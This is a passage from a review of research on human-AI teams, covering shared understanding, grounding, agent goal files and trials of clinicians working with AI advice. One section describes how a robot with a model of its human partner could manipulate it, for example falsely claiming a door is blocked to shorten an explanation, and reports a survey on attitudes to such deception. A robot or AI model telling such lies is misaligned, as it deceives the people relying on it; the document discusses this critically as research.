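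*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) tested a similar idea on real people. Teams of three searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft and left numbered markers to show each other which rooms contained victims. One player in each team had instructions that swapped the meanings of markers 1 and 2, and nobody had told the players that their instructions might differ. An AI agent had to work out which player had the swapped instructions from what the players saw and where they put their markers.

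The agent was right in 65% of 52 missions, compared with 33% for guessing. On another 12 missions it was right in 41% and human observers did no better than chance, but 12 missions are too few to show that the agent was better than the observers. The agent mostly failed when players hardly used the markers or gave them their own meaning, as when one player used marker 2 for rooms with rubble to clear. The agent was also helped by knowing that exactly one player had different instructions, which nobody could tell it in a real emergency.

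Detecting a misunderstanding helps only if the AI can act on it. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, tested a coach that can interrupt a team's task. The coach infers what each team member intends to do next, then estimates the team's expected score under those intentions and under the best common plan. If the common plan's advantage exceeds the penalty for interrupting by a set margin, the coach pauses the task and recommends that plan.

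In the first of two tasks, a person and a robot had to carry three heavy boxes to a truck. They had to lift each box together, but neither could see the whole scene and they could not talk. The coach counted each interruption as one time step and added a margin of five, so it spoke only if it expected to save more than six steps. In the second task, they had to rescue seven flood victims, some of whom they could reach only by repairing a bridge together.

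Sixty people took part, half of them with the coach. In the box-moving task, the average score was 90.8 with the coach and 78.6 without it. In the flood task, people rescued 6.1 victims on average with the coach and 5.3 without it. The coach interrupted about four times per attempt in the box task and twice in the flood task. It used a rough model of human behaviour, learned from 40 other people. When the researchers gave that model an intention and let it act, it succeeded within 20 steps 79% of the time in the box task and 58% in the flood task.

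This randomised trial is better evidence than the surgical simulations, but it does not isolate the benefit of modelling people. The coach could see the whole scene while the participants saw only part of it, so some of the improvement may have come simply from better-informed advice. A third group, with a coach that saw everything but inferred nobody's intentions, would have helped separate the two effects. Each participant worked with a robot, so the trial also does not show how well the coach would handle a misunderstanding between two people.

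### Narrow, mistaken and intrusive models

Hand-built models are limited because someone has to decide in advance which goals and beliefs matter and write rules for each. Andrews and colleagues report that early systems of this type performed badly in unexpected situations and on larger tasks. A small model can be enough for a known danger in a standard procedure. The protamine coach distinguishes only two beliefs, but mistaking one for the other can kill a patient. A small model is not enough for the coding agent, whose users may consider almost any file secret for reasons of their own.

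Learned models reduce manual work, but most of them describe people in general. Developers tend to collect data from many participants beforehand and then apply the resulting model to everyone. Such a system might predict that pathologists tend to grade high when unsure, and so mislead one who grades low.

A mistaken model of a person can also do more harm than no model. A robot that wrongly records that the medic heard the alarm would not tell her about it, whereas a robot with no information about her would. One reply is that an AI should act on its model only when it expects a clear benefit, as the coach in the 2025 trial did. Another is that people should be able to correct the model. While collecting data for that coach, Seo and colleagues replayed each attempt to the participants, who could correct the record of what they had intended. A surgical team could do the same in a debriefing,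 but this would be difficult during an operation.

The earlier worry was that people cannot learn to predict an AI that keeps changing. Research on older automation, which took over or gave back work depending on how busy the operator was, had mixed results but partly supports this worry. According to Andrews and colleagues, researchers broadly agreed that such systems should change sparingly, make every change clear as it happens, and come with training. But an AI can use a model of a person without changing its answers. In model reconciliation, for example, the robot adapts its explanation to the person but doesn't change its plan, so the person can still learn when its plans tend to be good.

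Modelling people also requires data about them, such as heart rate or eye movements to estimate workload, and a record of what they do on screen to infer their strategies. Staff may reasonably ask who else will see this data, since a record of when a nurse needs help would also show a manager which nurses need it most often.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati raise the more troubling problem that an AI with a model of a person can use it to manipulate that person, even when both want the same result. In the earthquake example, the robot needs to report two blockages to explain its route. It could instead make the single false claim that the left-hand door is blocked, since A and B both go through it. This explanation would be shorter and would satisfy the person just as well. The original method rules this out because it only permits changes that agree with the robot's own model, but an engineer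 could remove that restriction and get a robot that tells white lies.

In one study, 147 people judged several such deceptions in an imaginary rescue. Opinion was sharply divided, with most people clearly for or against. Participants judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so, but they were more comfortable with misleading a robot. People whom a robot had deceived in a real emergency might feel differently. Still, the results suggest that developers cannot count on everyone objecting to a deceptive teammate, so any rule that an AI must tell the truth has to be designed in deliberately.

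### Goals within goals

All these methods assume that a team has goals for the AI to represent. The Academies committee itself wrote that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear", and Quandt suggests that this is partly because members of a team have different goals at different levels. In his example, soldiers have to secure a position but cannot do so until pilots have destroyed a target, and both tasks contribute to the mission. But if the enemy has already abandoned the target, the aims of both groups change.

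The soldiers and pilots in this example have the same goal if "goal" means the success of the mission, but not if it means each group's immediate job. An AI that recorded only the mission could not predict what the pilots will do next, while one that recorded only each group's job would expect the pilots to bomb an empty building.

Under Jonker's definition, a researcher can handle this by asking the soldiers, the pilots and the AI the same questions about every level, such as what the mission is for, what has to happen before the soldiers move, and what the pilots should do if the target is empty. The soldiers and pilots can give the same answers even though they have different jobs. Goal alignment would then mean agreement about how the goals depend on one another, and no member would have to adopt another's goal.

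This gives designers something they can measure, but they still have to work out which questions to ask, and a mission may depend on one that nobody thought of. The answers can also go out of date. If the pilots see that the target is empty and the AI has no access to what they see, its model of them will be wrong until someone tells it.

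## The view that shared understanding has to be kept up by communication

Models that match when work begins can stop matching as soon as something changes, as when the pilots find their target empty. Some researchers conclude that human-AI teams mainly lack a way to build understanding together and repair it as they work. They would expect a team that starts with rough models and keeps correcting them to do better than one that starts with good models but never checks them.

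### How speakers check that they are understood

The idea comes from research on conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the process by which people establish that they have understood one another, and so add what they have said to their common ground. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Alan had spoken the whole question at the start, but he had not succeeded in asking it because Barbara had not understood the end.

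On this account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Silence is poor evidence, because the listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, or may have heard every word and misunderstood. Speakers therefore look for positive signs of understanding, such as a nod, continued attention or a relevant reply.

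If every "uh huh" needed its own acknowledgement, no conversation could end. Quandt found a similar regress in teammates' awareness of each other's awareness. Clark and Brennan's account avoids this regress because a fitting reply both shows understanding and continues the conversation, so nobody has to acknowledge it separately.

People stop checking once they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is stricter for a telephone number than for gossip. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. People also try to limit their combined effort. A speaker who can't remember a name may offer a rough description and let the listener supply it, because that takes less work than composing a perfect sentence alone.

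The effort needed to maintain shared understanding depends on the medium. Two people in a room can see what the other is looking at and interrupt as soon as something is unclear. They can't do this over email, but the writer can revise a message before sending it and the reader can go back to it later. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, adds that people who write to each other ground larger pieces at a time than people who talk. A file of instructions for an AI agent is similar to an email. The agent can consult it repeatedly, but the author can't see when the agent is confused and may not discover a misunderstanding until the agent has finished the job.

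### What automation needs to be a team player

The psychologist Gary Klein and his collaborators extended this account from conversation to coordinated work in general. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes two anaesthetists during brain surgery. While the senior one was out of the room, the patient's heart rate fell, and the junior one's treatment raised it too far. When the senior anaesthetist returned, he looked at the monitors and remarked that the patient was "nice and tachycardic" (the heart was beating fast). His colleague answered that this was better than "nice and bradycardic". The senior anaesthetist learned from this reply that the trouble had begun with a slow heart rate, and the two could then look for the cause together.

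They could be this brief because they had the same medical knowledge, but the senior anaesthetist could not learn from that knowledge what had happened while he was away. Klein and colleagues divide common ground into what people bring to the work, what has happened since they began, and where things stand now. A lasting mental model mostly supplies the first. Klein and colleagues therefore treat common ground as a process of testing, updating and repairing understanding, rather than a state of having the same knowledge.

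In a companion paper, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list four things that people need in order to act together:

- A "Basic Compact", which is a usually unspoken agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out.
- Mutual predictability, so that each can plan around what the others will do.
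- Directability, which is the capacity to change what another member is doing when priorities change.
- Common ground, which members have to maintain throughout.

Klein and colleagues borrow an example from Cohen and Levesque that shows what can happen when the first of these is missing. Bob follows Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. Suppose a friend arranged this and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and leave her, while she circles back to look for him. Both know how to drive in convoy, but they haven't confirmed with each other that they are doing so.

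Team members still need to communicate even when they all have the same information. During an army exercise that Klein and Woods's group observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander called one of his staff to make sure that the staff member had seen it. Bolstad and Endsley had counted a shared display as a shared task model in their 1999 experiment, but the commander did not rely on the display alone.

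Aircraft automation of the time often failed to provide such warnings. If ice built up on one wing, the automation could compensate for the lost lift without alerting the crew, who might discover the problem only when the system reached its limit and they had to take over. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off too early or too late because it doesn't adjust to what the crew is doing. Klein, Woods and colleagues thought in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact. At best, they expected agents to become teammates in the way a young child or novice can be.

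### A drone crew with an AI pilot

Klein's account still includes shared mental models, because people bring them to the work. Cooke, Gorman and colleagues went further in *Interactive team cognition* (2013), arguing that team cognition is an activity, not a property or a product, that researchers should study it at the level of the whole team, and that it cannot be separated from its context. *Team Cognition as Interaction*, a later summary of the theory, locates team cognition in the interactions between members, whereas earlier work located it in what individuals know and how the team divides that knowledge.

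On this theory, two crews whose members have the same mental models and give identical answers to a questionnaire could still differ in how well they think as crews, because one passes on news promptly and the other does not. But the theory also revives Klimoski and Mohammed's doubt, because if team cognition consists of interaction, it is hard to say what it explains about interaction.

Researchers tested these ideas with an AI teammate in a series of simulated drone experiments. A pilot, a navigator and a photographer fly one aircraft together, each doing a separate task. By 2009, developers were working on a program that could take the pilot's place. The program, which predates today's large language models, was a computational cognitive model, a simulation of how a person thinks. Its developers wanted it to judge situations, do the task, and understand and produce language as a human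 would.

*How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes the design of the experiment that Myers and colleagues used to evaluate the program. All crews communicated by text, in sessions of about six and a half hours, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Pilot | Navigator and photographer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A novice | Novices |
| Expert | A person skilled at flying the simulated drone | Novices |
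| Synthetic | The cognitive model | Novices |

The control crews provide a baseline for what ordinary beginners achieve. In the expert crews, a good human pilot worked with two beginners, so their results show how much such a pilot can help and what the program lacked.

Coordinated awareness of situation by teams, a measure from this line of research, judges a crew by how its members respond together to an unexpected event, or "roadblock", rather than by what each of them can recite. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review that draws on the drone research, reports that teams of people and autonomous systems scored significantly lower on this measure than all-human teams, and that they had trouble reorganising themselves when they met a new kind of problem. The review attributes the lower scores to the artificial teammates' failure to anticipate and coordinate, especially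 at roadblocks.

The AI pilot did not volunteer information that its crewmates needed. Suppose a drone has to climb to avoid a storm, and the photographer's camera settings depend on the drone's height. A good human pilot would mention the climb before the photographer took a blurred picture. If the pilot only answers questions, the photographer has to guess that there is something to ask about.

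This result supports the importance of communication, but it doesn't show why the program failed to communicate. To volunteer the height, a pilot has to know that the photographer needs it, which is the kind of knowledge that Stout and colleagues thought crew members should have of each other. Supporters of the previous view could say that the program was silent because it lacked a team model. The experiments compared whole pilots, so they cannot separate this explanation from a fault in communication itself. Results from one early program also cannot show how a current system would behave in the same role.

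### Designing for dependence

Developers can work out beforehand what people and AI systems will need from each other and build channels to provide it, rather than wait for AI that communicates more. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2014) offers a method for this.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish "hard" dependencies, without which the joint activity cannot go ahead, from "soft" ones, which offer a chance to do it better. A robot that can lift at most 50 pounds has a hard dependency on someone else when the load is heavier. A warning to watch your step, or a remark that it has started to rain, addresses a soft one. When the AI pilot didn't tell its crewmates something they needed to know, it would often have been neglecting a soft dependency. In the experience of Johnson and colleagues, great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

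The method starts by breaking the work into tasks and listing the knowledge, skills and resources each requires. The designer then judges how well each team member could do each task alone and how much the others could help. For example, a robot that fetches coffee mugs may sometimes fail to recognise one. It can attempt the job alone, but a person could make it more reliable. The designer then decides whether to support that relationship and, if so, how the robot will signal uncertainty and how the person will respond.

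Each supported relationship requires observability, predictability and directability. Observability means members can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge. Predictability means their actions are regular enough for others to plan around, and directability means they can influence one another. All three apply in both directions. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the field, describes a US Air Force system called IMPACT that gives one operator considerable directability over several unmanned vehicles. The operator can change any part of a plan at any time, and the system reassigns vehicles accordingly while following the operator's intent.

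The method also partly answers a question that Stout and colleagues left open, which is what teammates have to know in common. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how teammates rely on each other. The person needs to know when the robot is unsure about a mug, but not how it plans a path to the kitchen, unless she has to keep out of its way. Johnson and colleagues also warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little.

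But a designer can only provide for dependencies that somebody foresees. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found that research has largely neglected how teams form and how they improve over the long term. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that existing frameworks tend to treat the team as fixed, while in real work its roles and goals keep changing.

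### Build, act, drift, rebuild

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research, examines how office work with AI agents changes over weeks and months. Many teams now write their goals, plans and specifications into files that agents read before they act. These files stay the same until someone edits them, even when the team's intentions change. Lindley and colleagues use the term "coordination continuity" for a team's success in maintaining a workable basis for acting together.

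They describe the work as a cycle. People and agents build enough shared understanding to begin, then act on it. Their interpretations drift apart, partly because their actions have changed the situation, and they have to rebuild that understanding. The stages can overlap, and drift isn't always bad, since people who see a problem differently may still work well together. Drift does harm when they expect incompatible things of each other. In the paper, what an agent "understands" means only the records it keeps and the actions it takes.

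Three cases informed the cycle. The first is a small scientific team that works with large amounts of biological data. Between March and June 2026, the researchers interviewed four members and observed five working sessions. The team kept its notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared store that both people and agents could use. It also ran "question loops", in which an agent asked structured questions one at a time before any analysis began. Three colleagues gave three different answers to one of the questions.

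Until then, the disagreement had been hidden. The agent exposed it by asking a question, without having to know what any of the three believed, and they settled the matter by talking. Team members said they left such sessions with a common language and a clearer idea of where the work stood. But much of the talk that brought them together never reached the agent or the shared store. When one specialist passed an agent's code to another, the code showed what the agent had done but often not why.

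The second case is a machine-learning research team, and seven of its members took part. The team planned in quarters and two-week sprints and met weekly. Between meetings, members could believe they were pursuing the same objective while having slightly different ideas of its priorities or of what would count as success. Nobody noticed the differences until the next meeting. Agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

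For the third case, Lindley and colleagues examined the Assembly, a shared repository they worked in from March to October 2026. Its agents consulted the written goals first, but those goals often stayed fixed while the team's reasoning developed in meetings and in sessions with agents. The repository contained transcripts of the meetings, but there were 186 of them, and it had no records of the sessions with agents. An agent could therefore follow a goal file faithfully and work towards something the team no longer wanted.

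Lindley and colleagues infer that a file's contents must be accurate and its readers must also know its current status, which may differ from one reader to another. Their example is a goal file and a plan that they wrote for a meeting with an engineering group, and an agent that turned these into slides.

| What a reader needs to know | In the example |
|---|---|
| Is the file current or historical? | The goal was current when the agent used it, but would probably be historical soon after the meeting |
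| Has later work upheld or superseded it? | Changes to the slides might have left the original plan behind |
| Do people accept or oppose it? | Colleagues might support the goal to different degrees, and the engineers might want something else |
| Is the agent still fit for its role? | It might need revising before another meeting, once its sources have changed |

The framework is still untested. Lindley and colleagues drew it partly from these cases, so the cases can illustrate the framework but not confirm it. The groups were small, one consisted of the researchers themselves, and AI tools helped to analyse the data. Interviews and work records also do not measure anyone's mental model directly. The cases do show that each of these failures can happen in practice, even to people who have taken care over their shared files.

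### What checking costs

One objection is that all this communication takes time and attention, which shared mental models are supposed to save. Hoeft (2006) calls it an "oft-noted hypothesis" that shared mental models let people coordinate implicitly. A team that confirmed everything would lose that advantage, and an AI that asked about everything would be a nuisance. Advocates of communication recognise this problem. One of the ten challenges in the 2004 paper is to limit the time and attention that communication takes, and Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding.

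The reply is to save the checks for moments when a mistake would matter. Lindley and colleagues define "consequential moments" as those when someone is about to act on a record whose status is uncertain, and a misreading would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Likely signs are that the action is hard to reverse, responsibility is passing to someone else, or the team is committing to one interpretation.

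Suppose a goal file has a one in ten chance of being out of date, and a colleague would need two minutes to check it. If an agent is drafting slides that would take ten minutes to redo, going ahead without asking wastes an average of one minute, so the question isn't worth the interruption. If the agent is about to send the slides to a client, and a mistake would take five hours to put right, going ahead wastes an average of 30 minutes, so it should ask. The coach that Seo and colleagues tested in 2025 used a similar rule.

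An agent needs some knowledge of the task and the team to estimate these figures, so communication cannot replace stored models altogether, but it can make up for large gaps in them. The coding agent that might leak a secret file could follow a rule to ask before sending any file to an outside company, because nobody can take a file back once it is sent. It would then not need to know which files its user considers secret. The rule would fail if the agent sent files so often that the user began to approve every request without reading it. Lindley and colleagues cite evidence that people already give AI systems little feedback, and that much of it is poor.

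Checks that depend on somebody feeling unsure can also miss differences that nobody suspects. The members of the machine-learning team did not ask about their objective because each assumed that the others understood it in the same way. The scientists discovered their three different answers because they were asked the question as part of the question loop, whether or not anyone had a doubt. A team may therefore need to schedule the question in advance when a decision would be hard to reverse.

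## Does learning when to trust an AI make the team better?

A team would need fewer of these checks if its human members knew when the AI was likely to be wrong. On the one-sided view, the team lacks only this knowledge. Trials with clinicians are a good test of this because experts can settle the right answers in advance and the AI usually has no information about its user's habits.

### Two standards for a team

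A human-AI team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone. It achieves complementarity, which many reviews call synergy, if it also does better than the AI alone. Augmentation may be enough where the law requires a doctor to make the decision. Without such a law, a hospital has a reason to leave the doctor out if its AI does better alone than with the doctor.

In the earlier example, a doctor decides which of 100 patients need a follow-up programme. The AI is right for 90 of them, and the doctor is right 80% of the time for every type of patient. On average, their answers compare as follows:

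| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

Because the question has only two possible answers, the doctor and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. This happens with 26 patients, and her choice between them matters only in those cases. If she has no idea when to trust the AI and tosses a coin each time they disagree, the team can expect 85 correct decisions: the 72 that both get right, plus half of the 26. She would make 80 correct decisions alone, and the AI would make 90. To beat the AI, she has to choose the right answer in at least 19 of the 26 disagreements.

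Augmentation is therefore weak evidence that someone has learned when to trust an AI, since a person could achieve it by flipping a coin to decide whether to follow the AI's advice. When a person has the final say, complementarity is much better evidence, because it requires telling good advice from bad.

### What the reviews found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and produced 370 results. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

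On average, teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical team would do better than about 74% of people working alone. But the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The coin-tossing doctor would produce the same pattern.

Results depended heavily on which partner was stronger. The team beat both partners by 0.46 when people alone did better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI did better than people. Cabrera and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments that used equally accurate AI systems and the same interface. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

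The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Holstein and Satzger's argument that a person with the final say also needs a good model of the subject. For example, someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for overruling an AI about whether a review is fake.

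The type of task mattered too. Teams performed 0.27 worse than the better partner when they had to choose between fixed options, as in most diagnosis, and 0.19 better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the numbers. Its 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier set, but the results are similar. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35.

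Only 54 experiments in the new set had measured the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain than one would expect from the number of papers. People also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, better models do not seem to have removed the problem. Teams did better by both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons.

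The higher standard is slightly unfair to teams. Picking the better partner after seeing the results gives that partner credit for any good luck, and a hospital may not know beforehand which partner will be better. These problems might explain a small shortfall, but they are unlikely to explain one of half a standard deviation.

Even when people are the stronger partner, an AI may not improve their work. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams that checked whether quantitative social science research could be reproduced. Teams with an AI assistant did better than teams led by an AI, but no better than human-only teams.

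### Feedback and explanations

The 2024 review found that explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference to teams. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in that review's 74 papers had any chance to learn about the AI.

Most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment consisted of one session with 30 cases and no practice, and participants never found out whether they had been right. The Marvin player saw the result of every round and still needed about 45 rounds to learn one simple error boundary. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants learned the correct answer after each case, and only three of those ten looked at how people's use of the AI changed over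 time.

Berger and colleagues then compared conditions by how far teams beat or fell short of the better partner. The brackets give the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, according to their model.

| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34), from 98 results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00), from 272 results |
| AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), from 24 results | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), from 148 results |

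The clearest result is that teams did worse than the better partner working alone when the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback on whether those answers were right. With both explanations and feedback, teams tended to do better than either partner alone, but the estimated range for that gain includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

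None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, so these are comparisons between studies. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen tasks that are easier to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the other factors from the 2024 review, and the direction of the effect did not change. An unrecorded factor could still be responsible, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

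There is still good reason to expect feedback to matter, because learning an AI's error boundary requires knowing which of its answers were wrong. Without feedback, the doctor in the example knows only whether the AI agrees with her. If she counts every disagreement as an AI error, she will think it is wrong on 26 patients, although it is right on 18 of them. She will also miss the two errors they share. She will estimate its accuracy at 74% instead of 90%, and the boundary she learns will mostly reflect her own mistakes.

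Explanations alone cannot correct this, because an AI may explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. With feedback, she can learn which explanations tend to come with errors. For example, she might notice that the AI is wrong whenever it cites a normal blood pressure reading from years ago.

People's impressions of their own performance are a poor substitute for feedback. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) cites an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

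Feedback in hospitals is often late or incomplete. If a radiologist and an AI both miss a tumour on a scan, nobody may notice until it has grown. A doctor may therefore learn less about an AI from years of daily use than from an afternoon with old cases whose outcomes are known.

### When the advice is wrong

The pooled results for medicine resemble those for other fields. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies in clinical settings in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. They found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but teams rarely achieved full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

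The larger gain for juniors does not necessarily mean that they understood the AI better. A doctor who was right 60% of the time alone would reach 75% by tossing a coin whenever she and the AI disagreed. The more experienced doctor in the example would gain only five points this way. To find out whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad, researchers must look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong, and in some trials they plant errors for this purpose.

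*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. Automation bias is the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

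Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been even larger among those who did.

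Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would mislead doctors in this way. The trial cannot rule that out, because it compared wrong and correct advice from the same AI. Doctors might have been just as misled by a wrong laboratory report or a colleague's mistaken opinion. If they believe any source too readily, they need to check more, whereas learning more about AI is the remedy if the problem is specific to AI.

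The trial is also weak evidence about the value of an accurate mental model. Six cases were too few for anyone to learn when ChatGPT would be wrong, and the doctors could not have learned from a general course which three recommendations the researchers had altered. The trial does show that a general warning about AI errors is not enough to catch a particular one.

The trial also did not include doctors working without AI, so it does not show whether bad advice is worse than none. A simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals suggests that it is. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy to well below baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

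Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

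The first ten cases probably gave the radiologists a false model of the system. Anyone who inferred that it was reliable was reasoning sensibly from what they had seen, like the doctor whose AI changed in an update without her knowledge. An error rate of 30% is also high for a product in use, so the effect may not be the same size in practice.

The study by Morey and colleagues is the most direct evidence that people can waste complementary strengths. It had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, participants saw no AI output, an AI-predicted risk of an emergency, the patient's vital signs with AI annotations, or both the prediction and the annotated vital signs.

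Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations did not significantly change the effect of the predictions.

The algorithm did badly on some routine cases that the nurses handled easily on their own. A nurse who knew this could have relied on her own judgment for those patients and on the algorithm for others. But misleading predictions led participants to treat emergencies as non-emergencies and vice versa, and further analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell when a prediction was right. This is to be expected of people with a poor model of the AI, but ten cases gave them little opportunity to form a better one.

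Artificial cases may exaggerate how easily clinicians defer to AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks. A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that doctors did little copying, but the notes would also have looked similar if doctors had ignored useful advice.

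### Judging separately, then comparing

A hospital can change how doctors and an AI work together instead of teaching the doctors more about the AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and others in which doctors with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone. Everett and colleagues wrote long instructions that made GPT-4 compare its analysis of a case with the doctor's. GPT-4 listed the diagnoses, marked who had suggested each, gave the evidence for and against each, and invited discussion.

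Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other 43 answered using conventional resources before consulting the AI.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
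| AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements helped the doctors, but neither team did better than the AI alone. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the AI afterwards. Some of their improvement may therefore come from taking a second look at the case, which can help even without an AI.

Everett and colleagues attribute the gain over the 2024 trial to the collaborative design, because the cases were identical and the AI alone scored about the same in both. This is plausible, but no group in the new trial used an ordinary chatbot, and doctors may have become more used to chatbots between the trials.

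The AI's second opinion was also less independent than the design intended. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not. When the AI had already seen the doctor's diagnoses, its agreement was weaker evidence that they were correct than it seemed. The software could prevent this by saving the AI's analysis before showing the AI the doctor's.

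This matters for the view that an AI should model its partner. Unlike the prostate assistant, the system received the doctor's opinion of the case, though no information about her usual mistakes. As a result, its answers moved towards hers. An AI that has a person's opinion should use it to explain a disagreement or find a gap, while keeping its own judgement of the case separate.

Conversation with the AI seems to have contributed little. Fourteen of the 43 doctors who answered first never wrote anything to the AI beyond what the task required, yet all 14 changed answers after seeing its analysis. For the final diagnosis and next steps, scores in this group improved in 52 of 146 cases and got worse in 12.

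The evidence so far suggests that doctors do better when they see the AI's analysis before committing to an opinion. On final diagnoses and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. Liu and colleagues found larger benefits when clinicians reviewed the case and the AI's output together. But when the AI outperforms the doctors, any arrangement that makes them follow it more often will raise their average score. Such an arrangement could also do more harm in cases where the AI is wrong, and these averages do not show whether it did.

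A team can also combine opinions without asking the doctor to judge the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which the most reliable diagnoses came from pooling the answers of several people and several AI systems. People and AI made different kinds of mistake, so one could make up for the other. This research, too, used written cases. More generally, Berger and colleagues consider it well documented that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements produces synergy.

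A formula can weight each partner's opinion by their past accuracy, so neither partner needs a mental model of the other to judge whose opinion to trust. This suits decisions with a fixed set of answers, but it would not help the surgeon and the anaesthetist, who have to act together while the situation changes.

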